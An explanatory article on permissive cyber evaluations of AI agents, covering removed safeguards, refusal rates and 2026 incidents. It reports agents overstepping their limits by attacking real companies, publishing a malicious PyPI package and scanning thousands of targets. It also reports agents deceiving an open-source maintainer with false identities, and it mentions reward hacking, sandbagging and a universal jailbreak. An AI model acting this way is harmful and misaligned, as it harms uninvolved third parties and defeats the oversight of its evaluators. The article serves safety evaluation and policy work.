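# Permissive cyber evaluations of AI agents: purpose, scope, safeguards and the deception of human reviewers

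## Hacking tests for AI agents and what makes one permissive

A cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can hack. AI companies and public bodies, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), run these tests before a model's release. The public normally uses a model with several layers of protection in place, including filters that block dangerous requests. In a permissive evaluation, testers deliberately remove some of those protections, and sometimes also connect the model to the open internet, to measure the most it can do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) calls these "deliberately permissive conditions" and describes the choices behind them as common practice. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models under test had acted against real systems, and in AISI's case the models had also tried to deceive real people.

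### How a cyber evaluation runs

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, over many steps to reach a goal. The model itself only produces text, so it writes a command, ordinary software runs the command and returns the output, and the model writes the next one. This loop can run for hours, and no person needs to approve the steps. Since a model can take in only so much text at once, the software periodically replaces the older part of the record with a summary, a process called compaction. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) note in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that compaction is widely used in long tasks.

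The evaluators begin by writing a prompt that sets the scene and states the goal. It should also make clear which systems the agent may attack. According to OpenAI (2026), whose model was among those tested, the prompt for the AISI evaluation that went wrong in July 2026 told agents to act as cybersecurity experts, compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. It listed the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not. Scope here means the systems and actions that the evaluators intend the agent to use. Any other action is out of scope, even if the prompt doesn't forbid it. AISI calls such actions "unsanctioned".

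The agent then gets a computer inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent away from other systems. OpenAI's technical report on its own incident lists the usual equipment as a command shell, the programming language Python, a browser and a way to install software packages. The agent uses this computer to attack a target the evaluators have built, which may be a single server or the whole network of a fictional company. Designers fill these targets with realistic detail because a test against an obviously unrealistic target would reveal little about real attacks.

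The evaluators hide a piece of data, called the flag, in the target solely to serve as proof of a break-in. An agent that submits the right flag has presumably broken in, so a program can score the attempt without human judgement. The same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators repeat each task and report a success rate. AISI averaged five runs per task for its recent models.

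Each run also leaves a transcript, the record of the agent's reasoning, messages and tool use. The transcript matters because a flag alone does not show how the agent got it. The agent might have found the answer in a place the designers forgot about, or looked it up. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a good score by a route that the task's designers did not intend. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so there is good reason to treat a success rate with some suspicion until someone has checked the runs behind it.

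### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

The simpler kind of test is the capture-the-flag task (CTF), a format borrowed from competitions between human hackers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a version in which the model receives a fictional scenario, is told that a secret is on another machine on the network, and has to break in and retrieve it by any method. In one scenario Claude, Anthropic's model, played an employee attacking their own company's internal systems. Anthropic began running cyber evaluations in February 2025 with 40 of these challenges.

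AI models have improved quickly at capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks. AISI sorts its tasks by difficulty, from ones for technical people without security training up to expert level. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that a year later Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, succeeded on 73% of them. But even a hard CTF tests only one or a few skills in isolation, while a real intrusion takes many steps across many machines, and a failure at any step can end the attack.

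Evaluators built cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for attack and defence exercises, to test the whole chain of an attack. AISI's "The Last Ones", for example, imitates the network of a small company. The agent has to explore the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes 32 steps grouped into 9 milestones, with credit for each milestone reached. Partial scores are useful because for a long time no model finished the range. AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16.

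AISI noted that The Last Ones was easier to attack than a real company because nobody was defending the network and the agent was not penalised for setting off alarms. It therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. That limit applies less to the range AISI reported on in December 2026. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the Zero Energy range has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, so a model has to find a weakness that the designers did not know they had left. Two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that AISI had spent five months building and securing the range, and that GPT-6.2 Astra's typical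 solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A simulated network still differs from a real company with a security team on call, but agents this skilled could do serious damage if they strayed from the simulation.

The two formats overlap. The July AISI evaluation, for example, took place on cyber ranges and still ended in a flag. A test counts as a range because of the size of its network and the length of the attack.

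### What evaluators can loosen

Evaluators can make a test more permissive by changing any one of at least five settings without changing the others.

The setting most often changed in permissive evaluations is the cyber classifier, a filter, separate from the model, that detects and blocks dangerous cyber activity. Because it is separate, a developer can switch it off for one customer or one test without altering the model. AISI can have developers do this because it is their trusted testing partner.

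Safety training makes the model itself refuse or avoid harmful actions, so its effects can't be switched off. OpenAI measured how strong these effects are with a set of prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden hacking help. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To test a model without safety training, a developer needs a different version, known as a helpful-only model, that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests.

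A model with its classifiers off is different from a helpful-only model, though people easily confuse the two. Anthropic said that the models in its own incidents ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring but had their safety training. There are also versions in between. OpenAI (2026) described the models in its July incident as having "reduced cyber refusals", which suggests a partial loosening. The difference affects what people can learn from an incident. They learn fairly little about the model on public sale when a helpful-only model attacks a stranger's server, but if a model with its safety training intact does the same, the training failed in that situation and might fail in others.

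Hacking tests can give agents no internet access, limited access or open access. OpenAI's test environment was meant to let agents install software packages through an internal server and reach nothing else. Anthropic's tests were meant to have no connection at all. AISI gave its agents open internet access on purpose, so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a human attacker. An agent's access can differ from what evaluators intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts its own incidents, where a misconfiguration left the connection open, with AISI's, where the open access was intentional.

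Evaluators limit time and computation more to control costs than for protection, but these limits affect the result just as much. They are usually set in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per run on its easier CTFs, 50 million on the harder ones and 100 million on The Last Ones, where Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. A low limit can therefore make a model look weaker than it is, but raising it gives a stuck agent much more time to try things that nobody planned for.

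Live monitoring means watching a run while it happens, with the power to flag or stop it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one AI agent reviews the actions and written reasoning of another, alongside ordinary network security. Sometimes this protection is missing even though evaluators never decided to remove it. In AISI's July evaluation, nobody had built a monitor for the test, and the institute's general security monitoring detected the problem only afterwards.

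The tests behind the three disclosures had their classifiers off in common and not a great deal else:

| Setting | OpenAI's internal test | Anthropic's CTF tasks | AISI's cyber ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Off | Off | Off |
| Safety training | Cyber refusals reduced | In place | In place |
| Internet access, as intended | Package installation only | None | Open |
| Live monitoring | Usual review systems absent; general security monitoring | Usual misuse monitoring absent | General security monitoring only |

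Later work at AISI shows that testers can switch off a model's safeguards while restricting its access to real systems. In their follow-up study, Järviniemi and colleagues again ran models with classifiers off, but they never executed the agents' commands. Separate software with no internet connection made up plausible replies instead, so a model could attempt an attack without affecting any real system. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened internet access and introduced real-time monitoring before resuming most of its regular evaluations. When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it still switched the cyber safeguards off.

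### Two kinds of human reviewer

An agent that deceives "a human reviewer" might be deceiving either of two quite different people.

An agent being tested may seek approval from an outsider, such as the maintainer of an open-source project. Much of the world's software comes from these projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to change. A person who wants a change submits it as a pull request, and a maintainer, often a volunteer, decides whether to accept it. An agent with internet access can also submit a pull request. The maintainer sees the proposed code, the account name and any accompanying messages, but has not agreed to take part in a test and has no particular reason to suspect one.

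The other is an evaluator who reads the transcript. This person knows that the author is an AI agent and can see its commands and usually its reasoning, including any false story as the agent composes it. The number of transcripts makes this review difficult. Anthropic's retrospective review covered 141,006 runs, and AISI combined automated scanning with expert reading even for the 122 runs of its July evaluation. Access may also be restricted, since transcripts of real attacks contain sensitive information. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a small number of researchers at each organisation could analyse the unredacted transcripts of the AISI incident, while a larger group worked from redacted copies.

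A false name may be enough to fool a maintainer, but it would not fool an evaluator who is reading the transcript. The evaluator is more likely to be misled by the agent's own account of what it is doing, such as a confident statement in its reasoning that the target is only a simulation.

### The disclosures of July and August 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that during an internal cyber evaluation its models had escaped their sandbox and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, where they looked for the test's solutions.

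On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations while working on capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks. The models believed they had no internet access.

On 4 August AISI disclosed that agents had taken 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the 122 runs of its evaluation. The most serious of these formed part of an attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project by using false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

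## Why evaluators remove protections before a test

Before releasing a model, a developer must decide who may use it and what safeguards it needs. Both decisions depend on what the model can do. A model that can break into a company's network needs more cyber safeguards than one that struggles with beginners' hacking exercises. If evaluators left the safeguards on during a test, a low score could mean either that the model is weak or that the safeguards work. Anthropic gives this reason for testing without the safeguards it ships. OpenAI also leaves safeguards off when it runs ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, because it wants to know the most its models can do before it designs their safeguards.

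A low score with the safeguards on offers limited reassurance, because attackers can sometimes get past them. When AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that defeats a model's safeguards across a class of requests. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied for the test and, according to the news site The Decoder, took six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

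An attacker who has a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, doesn't need a jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, points out that safety training changes how a model responds but leaves its underlying abilities in place, and that further training on harmful material can undo that change. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret, so an attacker would have to steal them, but other developers publish theirs for anyone to download and modify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two such published models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If this continues, hacking abilities that a developer keeps behind safeguards today will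 be available without them in less than a year.

The argument for removing protections assumes that the test itself does no harm. Anthropic acknowledges that removing them is safe only if evaluators contain the test properly, which they failed to do in its own incidents.

### How much a refusal can hide

A made-up example shows how refusals distort a result. Suppose a model solves a certain hacking task in 10% of its genuine attempts but refuses to try 80% of the time. Its measured success rate is

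0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 2%.

Now suppose the evaluators run the task ten times, as AISI did with Claude Mythos Preview on its company-network range. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing at least one success is

- without refusals: 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%
- with refusals: 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

So the evaluators would probably discover the ability in the first case and probably miss it in the second. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, they would need 29 attempts without refusals and 149 with them. The extra attempts are expensive when a single one can use 100 million tokens. An attacker who has found a way around the refusals still has a 10% chance of success on each attempt and can keep trying.

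Evaluators can read the transcripts and exclude the refusals. This corrects the success rate but leaves, on average, only two genuine attempts out of ten, which is too few to learn much from.

Real refusals are also unlikely to be independent, since a model that refuses a task once will tend to refuse the same wording again. In the extreme case, where the model refuses either all ten attempts or none, the chance of seeing a success falls to 13%. Long tasks make the problem worse because a model can stop partway. A model with a 2% chance of refusing at each of the 32 steps of AISI's range would abandon nearly half of its runs.

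Evaluators can see when a model refuses, but a model might also perform badly on purpose without admitting it, which researchers call sandbagging. Removing refusals does not prevent this. In December 2025, AISI published a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

### How results feed safety frameworks

Large developers have published safety frameworks, which set out how they intend to manage severe risks from their models. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, each of which describes a dangerous ability and commits the company to further assessment, stronger safeguards or limits on release once a model has it. The Frontier Model Forum finds that its members' thresholds for hacking have converged on two abilities: helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and carrying out an entire attack without human help.

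OpenAI's framework has two cyber thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing obstacles to hacking at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches "Critical" if, without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks. It also reaches "Critical" if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

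A single score, such as a 73% success rate on expert tasks, can't show by itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies combine several tests with expert judgement, but says it is still unclear which combination of evidence is enough. Many thresholds are also defined using words such as "significant" or "meaningful" help, which companies have to interpret themselves.

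OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra in 2026 shows how test results lead to safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra built a complete attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and therefore needed safeguards against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself, during development and before release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, monitoring of sessions in which the model uses tools, and encryption of its saved copies among the restrictions that followed. If Astra had refused to build the attacks, OpenAI might have placed it below the threshold and applied weaker safeguards.

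Permissive tests are only one part of this process. Developers often test a model before adding any safety measures, to find its maximum capability, then after adding safeguards, to see how well they work, and again close to release, because late changes in training may have made the model more capable.

### What each organisation removed

AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI all switched off the cyber classifiers in the tests behind their 2026 disclosures, but the models that AISI and Anthropic tested still had their safety training. Anthropic has since found one more incident of its own, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real system in January 2026.

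OpenAI removed the most protections. Its models refused fewer cyber requests, and they ran without the system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives the model before a user's request) and without auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before the software carries them out. Most of the activity came from an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

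AISI and Anthropic therefore left the models free to refuse, which raises the question of how often they would have done so.

### How often models refuse

Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, tested eight models on hacking tasks that they thought a model should turn down. Every target was presented as belonging to government, healthcare, the power grid or transport. In an easy version, the target was a bare practice server that the researchers made appear at a real web address. In a more realistic version, the agent saw a real organisation's website to which the researchers had added vulnerable pages of their own. Each model made five attempts at 20 challenges in each version. The refusal rates were:

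| Model | Practice server at a real address | Realistic website |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 5% or less |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 5% or less |

Six of the eight models almost never refused in the realistic version, although some of them had refused nearly every time when the target was a toy. The likely explanation is the wording of the request. When asked afterwards why they had complied, the models most often cited the authorisation and scope stated in the prompt, neither of which they could verify. Few had based their decision on the target itself. In only 18 of 800 realistic runs did a model examine the website and then refuse. These after-the-fact explanations may not reflect what drove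 the decisions, but the refusal rates leave little doubt that framing matters a great deal.

Prompts for capability tests tend to resemble the request that models accepted. AISI's prompt, for example, described the agent as a cybersecurity expert and listed the networks in scope. Removing refusals would therefore probably have changed the test results very little for six of these eight models. A 5% refusal rate lowers the chance of seeing a success in the ten-attempt example above from 65% to 63%. The change would have been substantial for GPT-5.2, whose 62% refusal rate lowers the chance to 32%. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that AISI and its American counterpart tested in July 2026, also helped with exploit development and offensive operations without objecting.

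Newer models may well refuse more, as GPT-6 Astra did when OpenAI tried to trick it into giving hacking help. Those prompts were unlike evaluation tasks, so its refusal rate can't be used directly in the calculation. But better safety training will generally make capability harder to measure without a helpful-only model.

The case for removing classifiers is much clearer than the case for removing safety training. OpenAI found that its production safeguards would have flagged the high-risk answers models gave in ExploitGym, and Anthropic believes that its own would have blocked what its models did in the three incidents. Tests with these classifiers on would have measured mainly the classifiers. Evaluators have more choice about safety training. They can count the refusals in a first set of transcripts and ask the developer for a helpful-only model if there are many.

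### What the tests have found

After its first evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI received a newer version of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed the company-network range in 6 of 10 attempts. The first version and GPT-5.5 each completed it in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, two equally capable models could easily get 3 and 6 by luck. The newer version's result on a second range, Cooling Tower, is more convincing. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, and no model had completed it before. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office computers that come before the control system, while the newer one finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

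AISI also uses a set of narrower hacking tasks to estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted.

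The exact rate is uncertain because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest, and because only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more. However, the pre-Mythos doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Data on software tasks from METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

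The figures also understate what the models could do, because AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. Even so, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. A test that models nearly always pass is no longer useful for comparing them, and AISI said it was developing harder ones, including new cyber ranges.

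Conclusions about capability go out of date quickly. Irregular builds hacking tests for AI developers, and its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that publicly available models' success rate on its hardest private tasks rose from almost zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn. Irregular still judged that models couldn't carry out a complete intrusion without human help. Within months, Mythos Preview had completed a simulated intrusion, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them.

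Removing protections isn't enough to reveal a model's full ability. Evaluators also have to elicit its best performance by giving it good tools, enough computing time and well-designed instructions. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) improved an agent's performance on a set of CTF tasks by more than 40% in relative terms, equivalent to going from 50% to over 70%. They did this without outside assistance, using as much computing power as one high-end AI chip provides in eight hours. Hacking suits this kind of improvement because an attack either works or fails, so an attacker can easily tell which changes help. Evaluators who test only a basic agent will therefore underestimate what a determined attacker could achieve, even if they remove every safeguard.

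Sometimes, however, evaluators can find dangerous capabilities in an ordinary product without removing its protections. In 2025, RAND, an American research institute, gave people a set of CTF challenges and let some of them use the leading chatbots of the time. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges despite having eight hours. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's publicly available coding agent. It solved every one in under an hour, at a total cost below $20. The researchers used simple prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process froze.

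The second experiment didn't include a new group of novices, so it didn't directly measure how much AI helps them. But when an agent does nearly all the work, the user's skill makes little difference. RAND also got this result without anyone removing a safeguard, so testing the product as sold was enough to reveal the ability for CTF tasks at this level.

### Do the scores measure real-world risk?

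One objection is that a score on a hacking test is a poor guide to how much harm a model will cause. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) points out that risk also depends on how often attackers would use an ability and how much damage they would do with it. Attackers are more likely to adopt AI if it saves them money, lets them attack many targets at once, requires little skill or helps them avoid detection. The damage depends on which attackers adopt AI and whether it makes new kinds of attack possible.

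Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, illustrates the point. Researchers had shown that language models could write effective phishing emails, and many expected a surge in attacks after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in 2023. Another organisation's count of phishing attacks dropped suddenly that year when a provider of free website addresses closed. Writing the emails seems never to have been what held phishers back.

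Later evidence has answered part of the objection. RAND's results bear directly on cost and skill, two of the conditions for adoption that Lukošiūtė and Swanda name. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that agents can use these abilities against real companies as well as simulated ones. Neither shows how many criminals will use such agents or how well defenders will respond. Sperisen and colleagues themselves note that AI may also strengthen defenders, an effect that testing attacks alone can't measure. They call for tests with defenders who can detect and counter the agent.

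The objection is therefore right about high scores, which show that a certain kind of harm is possible but not how likely it is. Low scores are more informative, because attackers can't use an ability that a model doesn't have. In November 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a model is safe because it lacks offensive cyber capabilities. Such an argument is convincing only if evaluators have removed the model's refusals and tried hard to make it succeed. Developers of the leading models can hardly use this argument any more, since their models now complete difficult simulated attacks. Permissive tests mostly help these developers decide how strong their safeguards need to be.

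### Capability and propensity

A second objection is that a model without its protections may behave quite differently from the product people use. This is true, and it concerns the difference between capability and propensity. Capability is what a model can do when it tries, while propensity is how likely it is to do something in a particular situation, including things nobody asked for. ExploitGym was built to measure whether models could develop working attacks, not how likely they were to attack Hugging Face during the test.

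After the July incident, OpenAI created a separate evaluation of how often models compromise infrastructure outside the task while working on ExploitGym. It compared the lightweight system prompts OpenAI uses for research models with the system prompts and harnesses of its products. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. With the ChatGPT harness and system prompt, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. Preliminary experiments with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, produced a similar drop, to less than 1% of the baseline rate.

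This is a large effect, and a good reason not to treat the July incident as a forecast of how ChatGPT will behave. But OpenAI says the tendency "can" fall this far, which may describe the best case, and it ran the comparison itself after the incident. It also reports a ratio without the underlying rates, so the remaining risk is hard to judge. Products handle far more tasks than evaluations do, so even a rare behaviour could occur fairly often.

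The result may also point to a safer way to run permissive tests. OpenAI obtained the reduction by changing the harness and the instructions, which are separate from the classifiers. Evaluators could therefore switch off the classifiers and still give the model a production-style prompt that tells it to stay within bounds. They would need to check that the prompt didn't also lower hacking scores, because a prompt that did would hide the model's ability, as refusals do.

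Different propensities don't always improve together. GPT-6 Astra refuses harmful requests far more often than its predecessor. Yet AISI found in September 2026 that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people install. Refusing a harmful request and staying within the limits of an accepted task are evidently different skills, so a developer has to test for both.

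OpenAI notes that models in training and evaluation often run without the safeguards it uses in its products. Any company that works this way already faces the risks of running less protected models inside its own systems, and a permissive test provides direct evidence about those risks.

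## How the limits of a test are stated to the agent

When an agent's cyber classifiers are off, only its safety training, the limits of the network it runs on and its instructions keep it on its intended targets. In AISI's July evaluation, the network let agents reach the whole internet, so keeping them on target depended heavily on the instructions. *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a commentary on the incident by the technology company Chaos Labs, calls the prompt "the only primary boundary" on the agents' behaviour.

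### What a statement of scope has to settle

Before an agent starts, its instructions should specify which systems it may attack, which methods it may use, whether it can reach the internet, whether it may contact people, and when it should stop and ask.

Targets are the easiest of these limits to state precisely. On a private network an address normally belongs to one machine, so a list of addresses leaves little room for mistakes. A fictional company's name is much less precise, because a real company may have the same name.

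An agent needs a separate rule about methods because permission to attack a server doesn't specify which methods the agent may use. The agent could look for a flaw in the server's software, trick an employee into handing over a password, or plant malicious code in something the employee will install. The last two methods can affect people who aren't targets of the test.

The agent also needs to know what any internet access is for. It can use the same connection to download a tool or message a stranger, and permission to do one doesn't obviously include the other. A rule about contacting people can be useful even in a simulation that contains no people, because an agent with a connection can write to anyone who has a public email address.

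During a test, the instructions may stop matching what the agent finds. For example, its target may not respond, or a machine outside the exercise may respond instead. Unless the evaluators have told it to stop when this happens, an agent told to retrieve a flag will probably look for another way to get it.

### Rules of engagement for human testers

Companies hire human penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Before work starts, the client and the testers settle much the same questions in a written document called the rules of engagement. It typically lists the addresses the testers may attack and the systems they must leave alone, sets the dates and hours of the test, specifies whether they may try to deceive staff, and gives phone numbers to call if something goes wrong. It also records the client's consent. Without that consent the testers could be committing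 a crime, since most countries outlaw breaking into other people's computers.

Human testers have a legal reason to leave alone any system that the scope document doesn't mention. If it doesn't mention the client's payroll provider, for example, a tester should assume that the provider is off limits, because the client can't consent on another company's behalf. An AI agent may take the omission as permission to test the provider.

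AI developers and outside evaluators can make agreements of this kind too. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI said it would review how it and its testing partners agree on scope, assess requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and set expectations for isolation, monitoring, password handling and when to stop a test. But these agreements are between organisations, and an agent, unlike a human tester, can't read the terms unless someone copies them into its prompt.

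An agent may also have nobody to ask. *Not an Isolated Case* (Pignati, 2026) describes AISI's agents as working without human involvement until they solved the challenge or ran out of budget. Telling an agent in such a setup to stop and ask achieves little unless the evaluators also give it a way to ask and someone to answer.

### The three Anthropic incidents at Irregular

When the instructions are wrong about the network, an agent can reach systems outside the test, as happened in Anthropic's evaluations. In July 2026 the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. All six involved test environments from Irregular, and together they affected three organisations.

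Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Irregular's environment did have internet access. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, so neither the people who wrote the instructions nor those who ran the network noticed the contradiction. Axios corrected its article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to say that the models had not escaped, because the connection was already open.

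#### The fictional company with a real domain name

The incident with the most serious impact began with a made-up name that matched a real domain. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a production database, the live database a business relies on. Irregular normally checks that a fictional name doesn't belong to an existing company or website, but this time it missed the domain, which was little known.

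The instructions gave the agent the fictional company's name and the internal addresses where it would find the target. In the vast majority of runs, models stayed inside the simulation. But in four runs Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found it could reach the real company over the internet, and attacked that company instead. It extracted passwords and other credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's real data.

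The internal addresses identified the right target exactly, but nobody had told Claude to attack only those addresses. When they seemed not to work, it could still use the name to look for the target.

Irregular now recommends checking domain names again before each run, because somebody may register one after the designers have chosen it. Designers could also use one of the few domain endings, such as ".test", that internet standards reserve so that nobody can register names under them. That would prevent a test's domain from matching a real one but make the test less realistic, since a model would probably recognise the ending as artificial.

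#### The package that ran on 15 real systems

In one run of another scenario, Claude Mythos 5 found a fictional company's setup instructions for new developers, which included installing a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. No package of that name existed. Mythos 5 created a malicious package with that name and published it, expecting the company's computers to install it.

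Mythos 5 published the package on the real PyPI. Registering there took many steps, including failed attempts to get money to pay for a service it needed. The package stayed online for about an hour, during which 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a scanner at a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The code sent the company's credentials back to Mythos 5, which used them to get further into the company's systems. PyPI's security systems then removed the package.

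Mythos 5 had not picked the security company as a target and had no information that it existed when it published the package. A scope statement therefore needs more than a list of permitted targets. An agent could aim its attack only at the fictional company on its list and still choose a method that harmed anyone who installed the code.

#### The scan of about 9,000 targets

The third scenario involved a research model that Anthropic used for internal testing. When the model couldn't reach its fictional target, it looked for others online, scanning roughly 9,000, and broke into one company's web application using basic, well-known techniques. Later in the run, it concluded that the company was real, and it stopped. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 had carried on, each with a different view of what it was attacking.

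A human tester with a list of authorised addresses would not have been allowed to scan even one target outside it, let alone 9,000. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have used the internet at all if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in and out of scope.

### OpenAI's disclosure about Irregular

On 29 July Irregular notified OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had attacked a real website during a capture-the-flag evaluation. OpenAI's account is very similar to Anthropic's. The instructions ruled out internet access but a misconfiguration provided it, and the fictional target's name matched a real domain. The model appears to have exploited a basic security weakness, and it also found credentials and used them to operate the site. When OpenAI published its account on 4 August, Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data, but its audit was unfinished.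 This incident is separate from the one at Hugging Face.

Irregular treats the disclosures as concerning one underlying issue and says models from "a few" of its customers were involved. One model also strayed to another site with a somewhat similar name, where it obtained publicly posted credentials. Irregular argues that the episode shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the domain lacked several common protections and most leading models could have broken into it easily.

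Irregular chose the name, so it has an interest in this reading, but the evidence partly supports it. When models from different developers make the same mistake in the same scenario, a flaw in the scenario is a better explanation than a flaw in one developer's training. It isn't a complete explanation, because nearly all runs of the flawed scenario stayed inside the simulation. Irregular says incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. By then, an agent has often tried the obvious routes.

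### Internet access on paper and in practice

AISI's agents also had open internet access, but AISI had given it to them deliberately. The three sets of instructions compare as follows:

| Test | What evaluators told the agent about the internet | What the agent could reach | What evaluators told it about targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models at Irregular | It had no access | The open internet, by mistake | A task to complete, with no limits on where to look for the flag |
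| OpenAI's models at Irregular | It had no access | The open internet, by mistake | A fictional target whose name matched a real domain |
| AISI's cyber ranges | No rules on how to use it | The open internet, on purpose | Networks in scope and several systems out of scope |

A false statement about the network can do more harm than saying nothing about it. An agent that trusts the statement has reason to conclude that everything it can reach is part of the simulation. Realistic details may not correct this mistake, because evaluators deliberately include such details in simulations. Anthropic calls its models' conclusion arguably reasonable and thinks Claude might have behaved differently if it had been told in the prompt that it had internet access.

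AISI's agents had no such false assurance, but some of them still acted against real people. An accurate description of the network is therefore necessary but not enough to prevent such actions.

### The wording of AISI's prompt

AISI published its prompts in an appendix to its technical report, so readers can compare what it intended with what it wrote. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes several passages. AISI cast the agents as cybersecurity experts, set their goal, called the task a penetration test, listed the available tools and told the agents to use a virtual environment, a self-contained set of software, if they needed to install new packages.

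The line about packages at least implies that the agent may download software. A reader's comment on a blog post by the security technologist Bruce Schneier quotes another line, in which AISI urged agents not to give up if their first approach failed and to "try different methods and tools". Evaluators have good reason to encourage this, since a model that gives up early will look weaker than it is. But AISI told agents to widen their search without stating its limits.

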